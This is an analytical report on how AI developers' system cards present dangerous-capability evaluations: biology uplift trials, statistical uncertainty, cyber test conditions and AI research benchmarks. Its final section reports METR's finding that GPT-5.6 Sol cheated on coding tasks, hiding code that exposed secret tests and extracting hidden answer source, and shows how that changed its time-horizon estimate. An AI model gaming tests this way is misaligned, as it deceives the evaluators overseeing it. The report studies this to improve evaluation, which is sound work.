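The table shows what the Future of Life Institute recorded about human comparisons in five companies' ChemBio tests, and whether each company reported an uplift trial for its model. The institute stopped collecting evidence before Muse Spark 1.3 and Grok 4.6 came out, so the table covers earlier versions of both.

| Model | Human comparison | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
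| Claude Opus 4.7 | Expert scores | None; two for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 people with PhDs on ProtocolQA, 12 on TroubleshootingBench | None mentioned |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the Gemini 3 Pro report | Web baseline for red-teaming scenarios | None in the card; the earlier report cites an outside laboratory trial |
| Muse Spark | None noted; compared with other models | None mentioned |
| Grok 4.1 | Human baselines, with no details noted | None mentioned |

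The institute's notes record the number of experts for only one of the five, OpenAI. Even there, "PhD" is a loose description, because someone with a doctorate in ecology may never have worked with viruses.

A missing human baseline matters most when a developer argues that its model is below a threshold. Meta had already treated Muse Spark without safeguards as high risk, so an expert score would only have made its conclusion easier to understand. Google needed the comparison more because it placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its alert threshold, the level at which it examines a model more closely. The Gemini card does not name a ChemBio test, so readers have neither a score nor anything to compare it with.

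The newest cards from Anthropic and OpenAI still include human comparisons, such as the experts' virology score in the Fable 5 card and the ProtocolQA threshold based on expert performance in the Astra card.

### Uplift trials in system cards

In the usual uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, both with internet access but only one with the model. If the groups are large enough, any clear difference in results is probably due to the model. Readers need the same facts about participants as for a baseline, as well as who judged the results and whether the judges knew which group each person was in.

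In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic described a controlled trial of how much AI could help people acquire and plan bioweapons. McCaslin and colleagues use it as an example of a test that can be very informative but loses value if outsiders can't examine how the developer ran it. The STREAM audit covered only benchmarks, so it did not assess how well Anthropic had reported this trial.

Anthropic has continued to run trials for some models, but it skipped them for Opus 4.7. According to the Future of Life Institute, one trial for Claude Opus 4.6 tested whether a model can act as an "expert creative biologist". In another, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. The Claude Mythos Preview card has sections on a virology protocol trial and a catastrophic scenario trial, and the Fable 5 card also reports a biological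 uplift trial.

That gap is defensible to some extent. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 less capable than Mythos Preview, so a trial of the stronger model gives a rough upper limit on what the weaker one could do. The argument holds only if the weaker model isn't better at the particular task, and Anthropic would need to make it explicitly.

The choice of participants also determines what a trial can show. Anthropic's virology trial for Opus 4.6 measured how much the model helped experts, so it is poor evidence about novices but relevant to the well-resourced attackers Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could help. A trial with undergraduates could not test that claim.

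The other companies provide less comparison with human performance. For Google, the Future of Life Institute points to Panoplia Laboratories' randomised trial of laboratory work, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google cited the trial's preliminary results in its Gemini 3 Pro report to address doubts about whether written tests reflect real-world risk.

A cheaper design gives people the same tests that models take. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight benchmarks, including the virology test and others that appear in system cards. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice tasks for two months. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did coding and agentic tasks, typically one each. Because of this overlap with system cards, a developer could report scores side by side for the model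 alone, novices alone and novices with the model. But all of the work takes place on a screen, so the design can't show how people would perform in a laboratory.

### A laboratory trial reported in detail

The fullest public account of an uplift trial comes from outside the developers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. This is the laboratory trial that CSIS cited, and almost certainly the one that the institute attributes to Panoplia, since the design, the models and one of the funders match. Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind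 and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

Hong and colleagues defined novices as people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They recruited participants around Boston through universities, social media and community events. About 81% were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. Before random assignment, they all had four hours of training in using AI models. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), and the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

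The researchers also report that they lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended, but before they learned which group each participant was in. Four people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

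On the main measure, 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a gap this small. But the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4 in a later analysis that combined all five tasks, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

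The trial was also less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer summarising the trial in one line of a system card could truthfully write "no significant uplift" or "an estimated 1.4-fold uplift", but neither would be adequate alone.

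On very hard tasks, a threshold in percentage points can miss an effect that a ratio would show clearly. In another of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points counts towards a higher risk rating. If AI had tripled the internet group's 6.6% success rate, the gain would have been only about 13 points.

The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult for people without a mentor, so a 69% success rate would have looked alarming without the internet group for comparison. More than half of that group also succeeded.

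The trial also shows why an expert baseline and an uplift trial can give different results. The researchers chose models that scored well on biology benchmarks, including the virology test and ProtocolQA, but those models did little to help novices finish. One explanation they offer is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, the models often suggested incorrect sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

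A determined attacker might get more help from the models than the trial's participants did. Participants may not have drawn out the models' full abilities, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models with specialised biology tools may help more.

Repeating a trial like this for every release would be impractical. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. They got access to GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended, and the companies had released newer models by the time the results came out in February 2026. Developers could more realistically run smaller planning trials themselves, cite the latest laboratory trial and explain how their new model differs from the models used in it.

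Reporting a trial properly takes far less effort than running one. Hong and colleagues cover eligibility, recruitment, pay and training in two paragraphs.

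## Do reports give sample sizes and uncertainty?

Developers give sample sizes and uncertainty for some tests but not others, often within the same card. The Fable 5 card gives the number of runs for two of its five automated ChemBio tests and charts the separate results. For the other three, the text gives neither a number of runs nor an interval, although one of the scores is just below the level that Anthropic treats as notable.

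### Items, runs and people

"Sample size" can mean any of three numbers. One is the number of items, meaning the questions or tasks in the test. A reader can use it to judge how well the score represents the wider skill, such as troubleshooting virology experiments in general.

The number of runs is how many times the model attempted each item. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing a software library for analysing test results, warns that scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

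Readers need the number of human participants to judge how far to trust a baseline or an uplift trial. OpenAI set its expert baseline for TroubleshootingBench at the 80th percentile score of 12 people with PhDs. There is about a 7% chance that all 12 scored below the true 80th percentile for similar experts, which would make the baseline too low.

Running a test many times can't make up for having few questions. A hundred runs of a 33-question test would show very precisely how the model does on those 33 questions, but not how it would do on others.

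### How far chance can move a score

The private set of bioweapons questions in the Claude Opus 4 card had 33 items. If a model got about half of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its score would run from about 33% to 67%. The interval is based on the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary by chance. The formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. Here the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/33), or about 8.7 percentage points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 points, either side of the score.

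The formula treats the 33 questions as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, an assumption that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes explicit. Weapons questions aren't really chosen this way, because specialists write them one at a time. But without some such assumption, the score describes only those 33 questions, and a safety claim has to cover more than that.

Suppose the developer decided in advance that a score below 60% rules out the dangerous ability, as in the example by McCaslin and colleagues. A model whose true score is 60% could still score about 50% by chance. It would get 16 or fewer of the 33 questions right about 12% of the time.

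If the model gets 19 right, or 58%, the rule-out is nearly worthless, because a model exactly at the threshold would score that low or lower in about 45% of tests. To keep the chance of a false rule-out below 5%, the developer would have to require 14 right answers or fewer, which is 42%. A score of 58% would meet that standard only if the test had about 1,600 questions.

A developer can account for uncertainty in a score by comparing the top of its confidence interval, instead of the score itself, with the threshold. Few ChemBio tests are large enough for the top of the interval to stay below the threshold when the score is just under it.

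The method of calculating a confidence interval also matters on small tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval of 74% to 89%. The formula above gives 76% to 90%. The paper's figures match the Wilson interval, which works better on small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. For 2 right answers out of 10, the Wilson interval is 6% to 51%, while the simple formula gives −5% to 45%, even though a score can't be below 0%.

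### Why the true interval is often wider

The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. OpenAI's scientists wrote three TroubleshootingBench questions about each protocol, and a model that misunderstands a protocol may well get all three wrong. If a 60-question test had 20 protocols and the model always got all three questions on a protocol right or all three wrong, the test would effectively have only 20 independent questions. The interval would then be about 1.7 times as wide as the simple formula gives.

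Miller, who works at Anthropic, measured this effect on three ordinary benchmarks using Anthropic's models. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage of text. The standard error was 1.88 times as large on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on another reading test. He also found that the intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report were probably too narrow on reading tests for this reason. Because the correction varies so much, a reader can't guess it without knowing how the developer grouped the questions.

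Repeated runs can make the reported interval too narrow in the same way. Ten runs of a 33-question test yield 330 answers, and a developer who treated them as independent would report an interval of about ±5 points. Miller shows how to calculate the interval correctly. If the questions range evenly from ones the model never solves to ones it always solves, ten runs narrow the interval from ±17 points to about ±11. More runs could not narrow it below about ±10, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 33 questions.

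Even under the reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, developers would give the confidence level and the number of runs but wouldn't have to say which kind of variation the interval covers. In one of the standard's model answers, an invented system averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The standard deviation across runs is 8.2 points, which accounts for the whole interval (2 × 8.2/√10 is 5.2, the interval's half-width). The interval therefore shows how much the average might move if the developer repeated the same questions, but not how much it might move with different ones. This gap seems worth fixing, because an interval based only on runs can be very narrow on a very small test.

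The number of questions a test needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 1,000 independent questions, assuming no random variation between runs. With a single sampled answer per question, his formula gives more than 3,500 questions, or about 90 if the test only has to detect a 20-point difference.

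### Average, best attempt or vote

A score also depends on how the developer combines several attempts. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the pass@k score is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would therefore score about 65% on pass@10, and a card could truthfully report either figure.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o* card of August 2024 reported a score of 69% on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting questions using "consensus@10", a rule under which ten attempts vote on the answer. Voting raises the score of a model that is usually right and lowers the score of one that is usually wrong. A model with a 10% success rate would almost never win a majority vote, so its reported score could be close to zero. For ordinary benchmarks, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* card counted a single attempt with no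 voting.

Readers can't calculate a model's success rate over several attempts from its average score. A model that averages 10% on a 100-question test might have a 10% chance on every question, in which case it would solve about 65% of them within ten attempts. Or it might solve only the same ten questions every time, and its score would still be 10% after ten attempts. Readers can't tell these models apart from the average without the results for each question, so a card should give both the average and the multi-attempt score. The difference matters for risk because extra attempts would help an attacker a great deal with the first model and not at all with the second.

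McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most useful figures in most cases. They argue that the maximum deserves extra weight for dangerous capabilities, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. That seems right, but a maximum is hard to interpret without the number of runs. In their invented example, where runs average 47.3% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, the same model's best score would typically be about 60% in ten runs and about 68% in a hundred.

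### What earlier cards gave

Reed and colleagues audited three cards from spring 2025, and only the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test. The audit's written findings don't compare the number of runs, and its grades for each criterion are in separate files. The audit lists the number of questions among the details that developers could easily copy from a benchmark's original paper.

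Under STREAM, Google's virology intervals qualify for at least partial credit, which requires an uncertainty measure and its confidence level. Full credit also requires the number of runs.

In its o1 system card, OpenAI gave the number of items for one test, a set of 50 open-ended questions on tacit knowledge, and reported that every o1 model "meaningfully" outperformed GPT-4o, by at least 11%. If that means 11 percentage points, the gap is five or six questions. With one answer per question and scores near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models is about ±20 points. Comparing the models question by question would narrow the interval, because both probably do badly on the same questions, but perhaps only to about ±14 points. The test as described therefore couldn't establish the improvement, though it may well have been real, since OpenAI had other evidence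 that o1 was stronger. Readers can calculate this uncertainty only because OpenAI published the number of questions.

### What the 2026 cards give

The Fable 5 card's reporting of sample sizes and uncertainty varies from test to test. The table shows what Anthropic states in the text and chart captions for its automated ChemBio tests of Mythos 5.

| Test | Items | Runs per model | Interval or spread | What the score is |
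|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | 2 tasks | Not stated | Not stated | End-to-end score for each task (0.77 and 0.91) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0.56, not labelled as an average or a best run |
| DNA synthesis screening | 10 pathogens | Not stated | Not stated | Number of pathogens passed (2) |
| RNA sequence design | 1 task | 8 | Separate runs and their range | Average, compared with 57 people |
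| Virus shell prediction | 1,000 sequences | 8 in each of five set-ups | Box plots and separate runs | Median in the text, average for the benchmark |

None of the five has a stated confidence interval or a formula for one. This matters less for the last two tests, because readers can see the spread of the runs. One of Anthropic's RNA charts leaves out runs that did worse than the median human, but a separate panel shows the full range.

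The missing numbers matter to different degrees for the other three. On the virology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and human experts averaged 0.221, a gap that would be clear even on a 33-question test. But Anthropic also describes 0.56 as an improvement on Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.50. That six-point gap could easily be chance on a test of 100 questions, but almost certainly wouldn't be on a test of 1,000.

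The long virology tasks are harder to judge. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of them, four points below its predecessor, and Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers. The system card doesn't give the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether the drop was more than chance. Anthropic treated the model as having the relevant ability anyway, so the drop didn't affect its conclusion.

For DNA synthesis screening, a model reaches Anthropic's "low concern" level only if it gets past at least one screening method for all ten pathogens. Chance tends to lower the result under this rule, whereas it raises a best-of-ten score. A model that succeeded with each pathogen 90% of the time would succeed with all ten in only about 35% of runs. Mythos 5 succeeded with two, far short of the level, but a single run could easily fail to identify a more capable model that was close to it.

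On the RNA task, Anthropic reports that one of the eight Mythos 5 runs produced a better design than any of the 57 people. This is limited evidence that the model outperforms people, because even if its runs were no better than the human ones, the best of all 65 attempts would come from the model about 12% of the time. The average of the eight runs is stronger evidence, because it exceeded the 75th percentile of the human participants.

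OpenAI gives the number of questions in Astra's tacit knowledge test, so readers can calculate an interval. Counting refusals as correct, Astra got 54 of 60 (90%), with a Wilson interval of 79.9% to 95.3%. Leaving out the 16 refusals and partial refusals, it got 38 of 44 (86%), with an interval of 73% to 94%. Both intervals include the 80% threshold, so the test doesn't establish whether Astra is above or below it. These intervals are calculations from the published counts, not OpenAI's figures, and they assume one independent answer per question.

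Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro card names no ChemBio test, so it reports no test items, runs or uncertainty intervals for that domain. Readers can't tell whether the result was close.

### Small groups of people

The human exercises in the Fable 5 card have the smallest samples. In one, Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with experts in using language models and asked each pair to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called the result the strongest signal from any single test that the model might help create novel weapons.

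If all six teams had been equally good, the top two would both have been generalist teams one time in five. The result is therefore consistent with the model having closed the gap between generalists and specialists, but a small exercise could also produce it if specialists still had a modest advantage. Anthropic describes no teams that worked without the model, so the size of the gap without it is also unknown. If the model did not close the gap, the error would be on the side of caution, since Anthropic used the result as evidence of danger.

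In a trial on novel chemical agents, seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet group, but that passage gives no statistical test and none of the ten scores, which a card could easily print. Anthropic may therefore be using "significant" in its everyday sense. Groups this small can differ by a statistically significant amount only if their scores hardly overlap. For a significant result on a standard rank test, the chemist with only the internet could do better in at most one of the 21 possible pairings across the two groups.

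Anthropic states the group sizes for all these exercises, so readers can make such calculations. A developer who wrote only that "generalists with the model outperformed specialists" would have given readers much less information and a much stronger impression of the result.

### Does statistical error matter much?

Chance variation is arguably a smaller problem than how the model is tested. A better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a hacking benchmark from 5% to 71%, and a different answer format on the virology test changed o1's score by 24 points. No plausible confidence interval around a decent-sized test is that wide. A narrow interval could even do harm if it made a badly elicited score look trustworthy.

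The AAIMES Network also points out that an AI grader that consistently misreads certain answers skews every result in the same direction, and that asking more questions doesn't correct this. It wants developers to disclose how thoroughly people checked such a grader, in addition to giving intervals.

This view has the right priorities when a score is far from the threshold. If a model scores 20% against a cutoff of 60%, it matters most whether better prompts could have closed the gap. Anthropic's reasoning in the Fable 5 card fits this view. Anthropic treated the automated tests for known weapons as one indicator among several and would have assumed the ability was present without strong evidence against it, so a confidence interval for the scores would not have changed the decision.

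This view is wrong when a score is close to the threshold, and good elicitation also depends on statistics more than the view implies. Testers improve their prompts by trying several and comparing the scores. In one of Miller's examples, a comparison on 198 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more with one answer per question, and 7.5 points or more with ten. A tester who runs a small test once per prompt could discard a prompt that helps or keep one that scored higher by chance.

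Errors from weak elicitation and from chance can also add up. A score of 14 right answers out of 33 would be just enough to rule out a true score of 60%. If better prompting would have raised the score by ten points, the model would have had about 17 right answers, too many to rule out 60%. A reader who knew only the interval would accept the claim, and a reader told only that the prompts were basic couldn't tell whether that mattered.

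A developer may have good reasons to keep a test small, since new questions take experts' time and extra runs take computing power. But it can calculate an interval from the results it already has, and *evalci* describes every routine in its library as decades old. Stating the numbers of items and runs takes one sentence and, unlike publishing an example question, reveals nothing that could help someone build a weapon.

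## How does reporting on cyber and AI research tests differ from reporting on biology?

Developers usually say more about tools and repeated attempts for cyber tests than for biology tests, but they compare the model with people less often. Fewer developers report AI research tests, but those who do make that comparison, typically by saying how long a task took a skilled researcher. These conclusions are tentative because the STREAM audit covered only ChemBio benchmarks, and nobody seems to have graded the other domains as closely. The evidence instead comes from the Future of Life Institute's notes on each company and from the cards themselves.

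### What eight developers reported in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of eight developers records the tests and methods used in each domain and how each developer classified its model under its own safety framework.

| Developer and model | ChemBio | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tests and methods; tested against its thresholds | Tests and methods; no formal threshold | Tests and methods; tested against its thresholds |
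| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Tests and methods; treated as High | Tests and methods; ongoing monitoring | Tests and methods; ongoing monitoring |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tests and methods; below the alert threshold | Tests and methods; past one alert threshold, below the capability levels | Tests and methods; below the capability levels |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Said it had tested; no details | Topics and general approach; no classification | None mentioned |
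| xAI, Grok 4 | Benchmarks and scores; no classification | Benchmarks and test software; no classification | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Said only that it had tested the released version | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google described tests and methods in all three domains, but they didn't always connect the results to a threshold. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at any safety level, so no cyber score would have triggered stronger safeguards under it.

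The institute also listed human baselines for all three companies' ChemBio tests but only model baselines for their cyber tests. The sheet is a rough guide, though, because it lists human and expert baselines for Google's ChemBio tests, while Reed and colleagues found that Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models.

### The conditions of a cyber test

Cyber tests take three main forms. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. In an exploit task, it gets real software and must find a flaw or turn a known one into a working attack. In a simulated network, or cyber range, it must move through many machines, as an intruder in a company's systems would.

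In cyber tests, a script can usually check whether the model has the flag or has run its own code on the target, so grading causes fewer problems than with written biology answers. The test conditions matter more, and a reader needs to know what tools and hints the model had, how many attempts and how much time it got, and whether anyone or anything was defending the target. The table shows what OpenAI wrote about these conditions in its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time. A dash means the card's text gives no figure, though a chart may.

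| Test | What the model starts with | Attempts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, 63 challenges | Linux machine with hacking tools | – | – |
| CVE-Bench, 34 web application challenges | A general goal, without source code | Average of 3 | – |
| ExploitBench, 41 flaws in a JavaScript engine | Source code, a description of the flaw and its fix | 5, with results combined | – |
| ExploitGym, 869 flaws | Source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | – | 2 hours and 6 hours |
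| SEC-Bench Pro, 183 flaws in JavaScript engines | Source code and the broad type of flaw | Single-attempt rate | Score plotted against tokens used |
| VulnLMP, widely used software | Source code and a research scaffold | – | Several days |

Cyber tests vary widely in how much they reveal to the model about the flaw. OpenAI ran CVE-Bench in its "zero-day" setting, where the model has to find the flaw itself. Scores from the benchmark's "one-day" setting, where the model is given a description of the flaw, would not be comparable. In ExploitBench, the model even sees the patch that fixed the flaw, which points it to the faulty code.

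The scoring rule matters just as much. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, although both tests start from known flaws. If OpenAI kept its GPT-5.6 scoring rules, ExploitBench gave credit for intermediate steps and combined the model's progress across five attempts, while ExploitGym gave credit only if the model ran unauthorised code on the target within the time limit. The two tests also use different software, so the rules probably explain only part of the gap. Still, a reader who saw only the ExploitBench score could conclude that Astra can exploit almost anything, and a reader who saw only the ExploitGym score could conclude that it fails more often than not.

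OpenAI also replaced its capture-the-flag set because models had solved nearly all of the old one. It picked 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them. Some of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures were bad luck, so it would look worse on this set than on a fresh set of equal difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol is surely better, but this set would exaggerate the improvement.

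### Whether anyone was defending

Tests on simulated networks come closest to a real attack, and their results depend most on the defences. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. According to OpenAI's summary, Sol finished it in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. On another simulated network, which had antivirus software on every machine, Sol never finished the attack. It reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 1 of 10.

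With only ten attempts, two equally good models would still show a gap as large as 7 against 2 about 7% of the time, and one as large as 3 against 1 more than half the time. Readers can work this out because OpenAI printed the counts. OpenAI also included AISI's caveat that the results apply to small networks with weak security, where the attacker already has access.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, measured evasion of defences separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a sharp increase in Astra's overall cyber ability, but Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. A card that reported only the undefended tests would leave out these limits. The July card reported a score of 56% for Sol on Irregular's evasion challenges, so Irregular may have changed the challenges or settings between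 the two reports.

### Cyber tests on the 2026 cards

The institute's 2026 notes cover Gemini 3.1 Pro and the predecessors of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra, Muse Spark 1.3 and Grok 4.6. A dash means the institute noted nothing.

| Model | Set-up for cyber tests | Compared with | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Extended thinking off, default settings, a tool for reasoning between steps | Other Claude models; human hours in one outside test | 10 per challenge on Cybench, 5 per case on a Firefox test |
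| GPT-5.5 | Linux machine with hacking tools | Other models | 16 on capture the flag and network tests, 3 on CVE-Bench |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the Gemini 3 Pro report | Planning scaffold, command line, Python and web search; with and without Deep Think | Other Gemini models | – |
| Muse Spark | Command line, Python and Linux hacking tools | Other models | Results for 1 to 30 attempts on Cybench |
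| Grok 4.1 | Version without safeguards | Other models and human experts | – |

This is a fuller record than the institute's notes on the same models' ChemBio tests, where the institute found repeated attempts in only one test each for OpenAI and Meta. The difference may be partly because cyber tests can't run without a scaffold, so a developer has to choose one and can easily describe it. Disclosing that a model had a command line also gives attackers no new information.

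The detail shows that some elicitation was weak. Anthropic used extended thinking in most of its ChemBio tests of Opus 4.7 but switched it off for cyber. The reasoning tool may have made up for this, but readers can't tell how much. Anthropic also experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training, so a low score could mean that the model never had the skill or that training had suppressed it. Someone who obtained the model's files might be able to restore a suppressed skill with further training, and the institute noted no test of whether this was possible.

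Cyber scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. For GPT-5.5's capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, based on 16 attempts per challenge. The usual method calculates this as the share of all possible sets of 12 attempts that contain a success. By that method, a model that solved a challenge once in 16 attempts would score 75% on it, although its average success rate would be 6%. Meta gives results for a range of 1 to 30 attempts, which is better than reporting either number alone.

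These measures are easy to mix up. The institute's own notes label Anthropic's Cybench result as pass@10 in one place and pass@1 in two others.

Cards still report uncertainty inconsistently. On AISI's expert-level tasks, OpenAI's July card gives Sol 95.0% ± 9.8%, a range that extends past 100%. Irregular's results in the same card are more useful because they include raw counts. On a test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. If the challenges are independent, two equally capable models would show a gap that large by chance about one time in ten. This fits Irregular's cautious conclusion that Sol was on a par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger.

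OpenAI gives the fewest numbers for VulnLMP, the test that mattered most. It used VulnLMP to argue that Sol was below its Critical level, because Sol produced no complete working exploit against any of the software it attacked. The text doesn't include the programs' names, how many there were, or the computing budget, so readers can't judge how hard OpenAI tried. OpenAI may have good reason not to name software with unpatched flaws, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of programs or the budget.

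### AI research tests and human working time

By June 2026 the institute had found no AI research tests for five of the nine companies it compared: xAI (for Grok 4.1), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. The table covers the other four.

| Model | Set-up for AI research tests | Compared with | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard and experimental scaffolds, helpful-only versions | The trend across earlier models; staff judgement and surveys | – |
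| GPT-5.5 | Command line, Python and graphics processors | Earlier GPT models; time lost by staff; medal standard in data science contests | Single-attempt rate on one test |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the Gemini 3 Pro report | An outside scaffold with minimal changes | Human-written solutions; earlier Gemini models | – |
| Muse Spark | Scaffold with graphics processors | Other models | 10 per task on one benchmark |

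These scores are easier to interpret when readers know how long the tasks took people. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI used 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. But the card doesn't include how many bugs took hours and how many took days, so readers can't tell whether a model fixed only the quick ones or a mixture.

OpenAI gives a more exact comparison on its NanoGPT test, in which the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. The score is the share of training time saved, (*t*₀ − *t*)/*t*₀, where *t*₀ is the original time and *t* is the new one. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains in about 28% of the original time. A solution that scored 60% would train in 40% of the original time, or about 1.4 times as long as the best human solution. Equal speedups add fewer points near the top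 of the scale, so halving the best human time would add only about 14 points.

Some changes to the tests have weakened the comparison with humans. MLE-Bench is a set of data science contests, and in the version used for GPT-5.5, a model succeeded if it reached the bronze-medal standard. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead ranked each solution against a pool of strong solutions it had generated using a scaffold with extra computing time. The revised test probably separates new models better, but readers can no longer use the score to compare a model with human competitors.

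OpenAI dropped another test, OPQA, partly because a review found that some problems had no solution under the test conditions. The GPT-5.5 version had 20 problems, each taken from a bottleneck that had delayed staff by at least a day. Each unsolvable problem lowers the highest possible score by five percentage points, so the error made the model look safer. OpenAI explained the error in the card for the next model.

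Google omitted two of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that each take people several hours, because those two needed internet access. Google disclosed this reasonable security choice, but the remaining five tasks are too few to show much about general research ability. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 internet access in a test of improving existing models, but allowed five hours instead of the full benchmark's ten. Both choices probably lower scores, which weakens any conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

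### How cheating changed one score from 11 hours to 270

Cheating is a bigger problem in cyber and AI research tests than in a biology quiz because the model works inside a computer system that may also contain the answers or the scoring program. Testers have to decide how to count a task the model completed by cheating.

The clearest example comes from METR (2026), a non-profit research group that measures AI systems' ability to complete long tasks. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans rather than the model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

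METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR then calculated the result in three ways.

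| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows why the rule matters. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take a person 12 hours, and a model solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two.

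- If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 40% of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 12 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it succeeds 80% of the time. Its horizon is then longer than 12 hours, and no task in the test is long enough to show by how much.
- If the testers drop the cheating attempts, four of the remaining six are successes, or 67%. The horizon is again beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate rests on less data.

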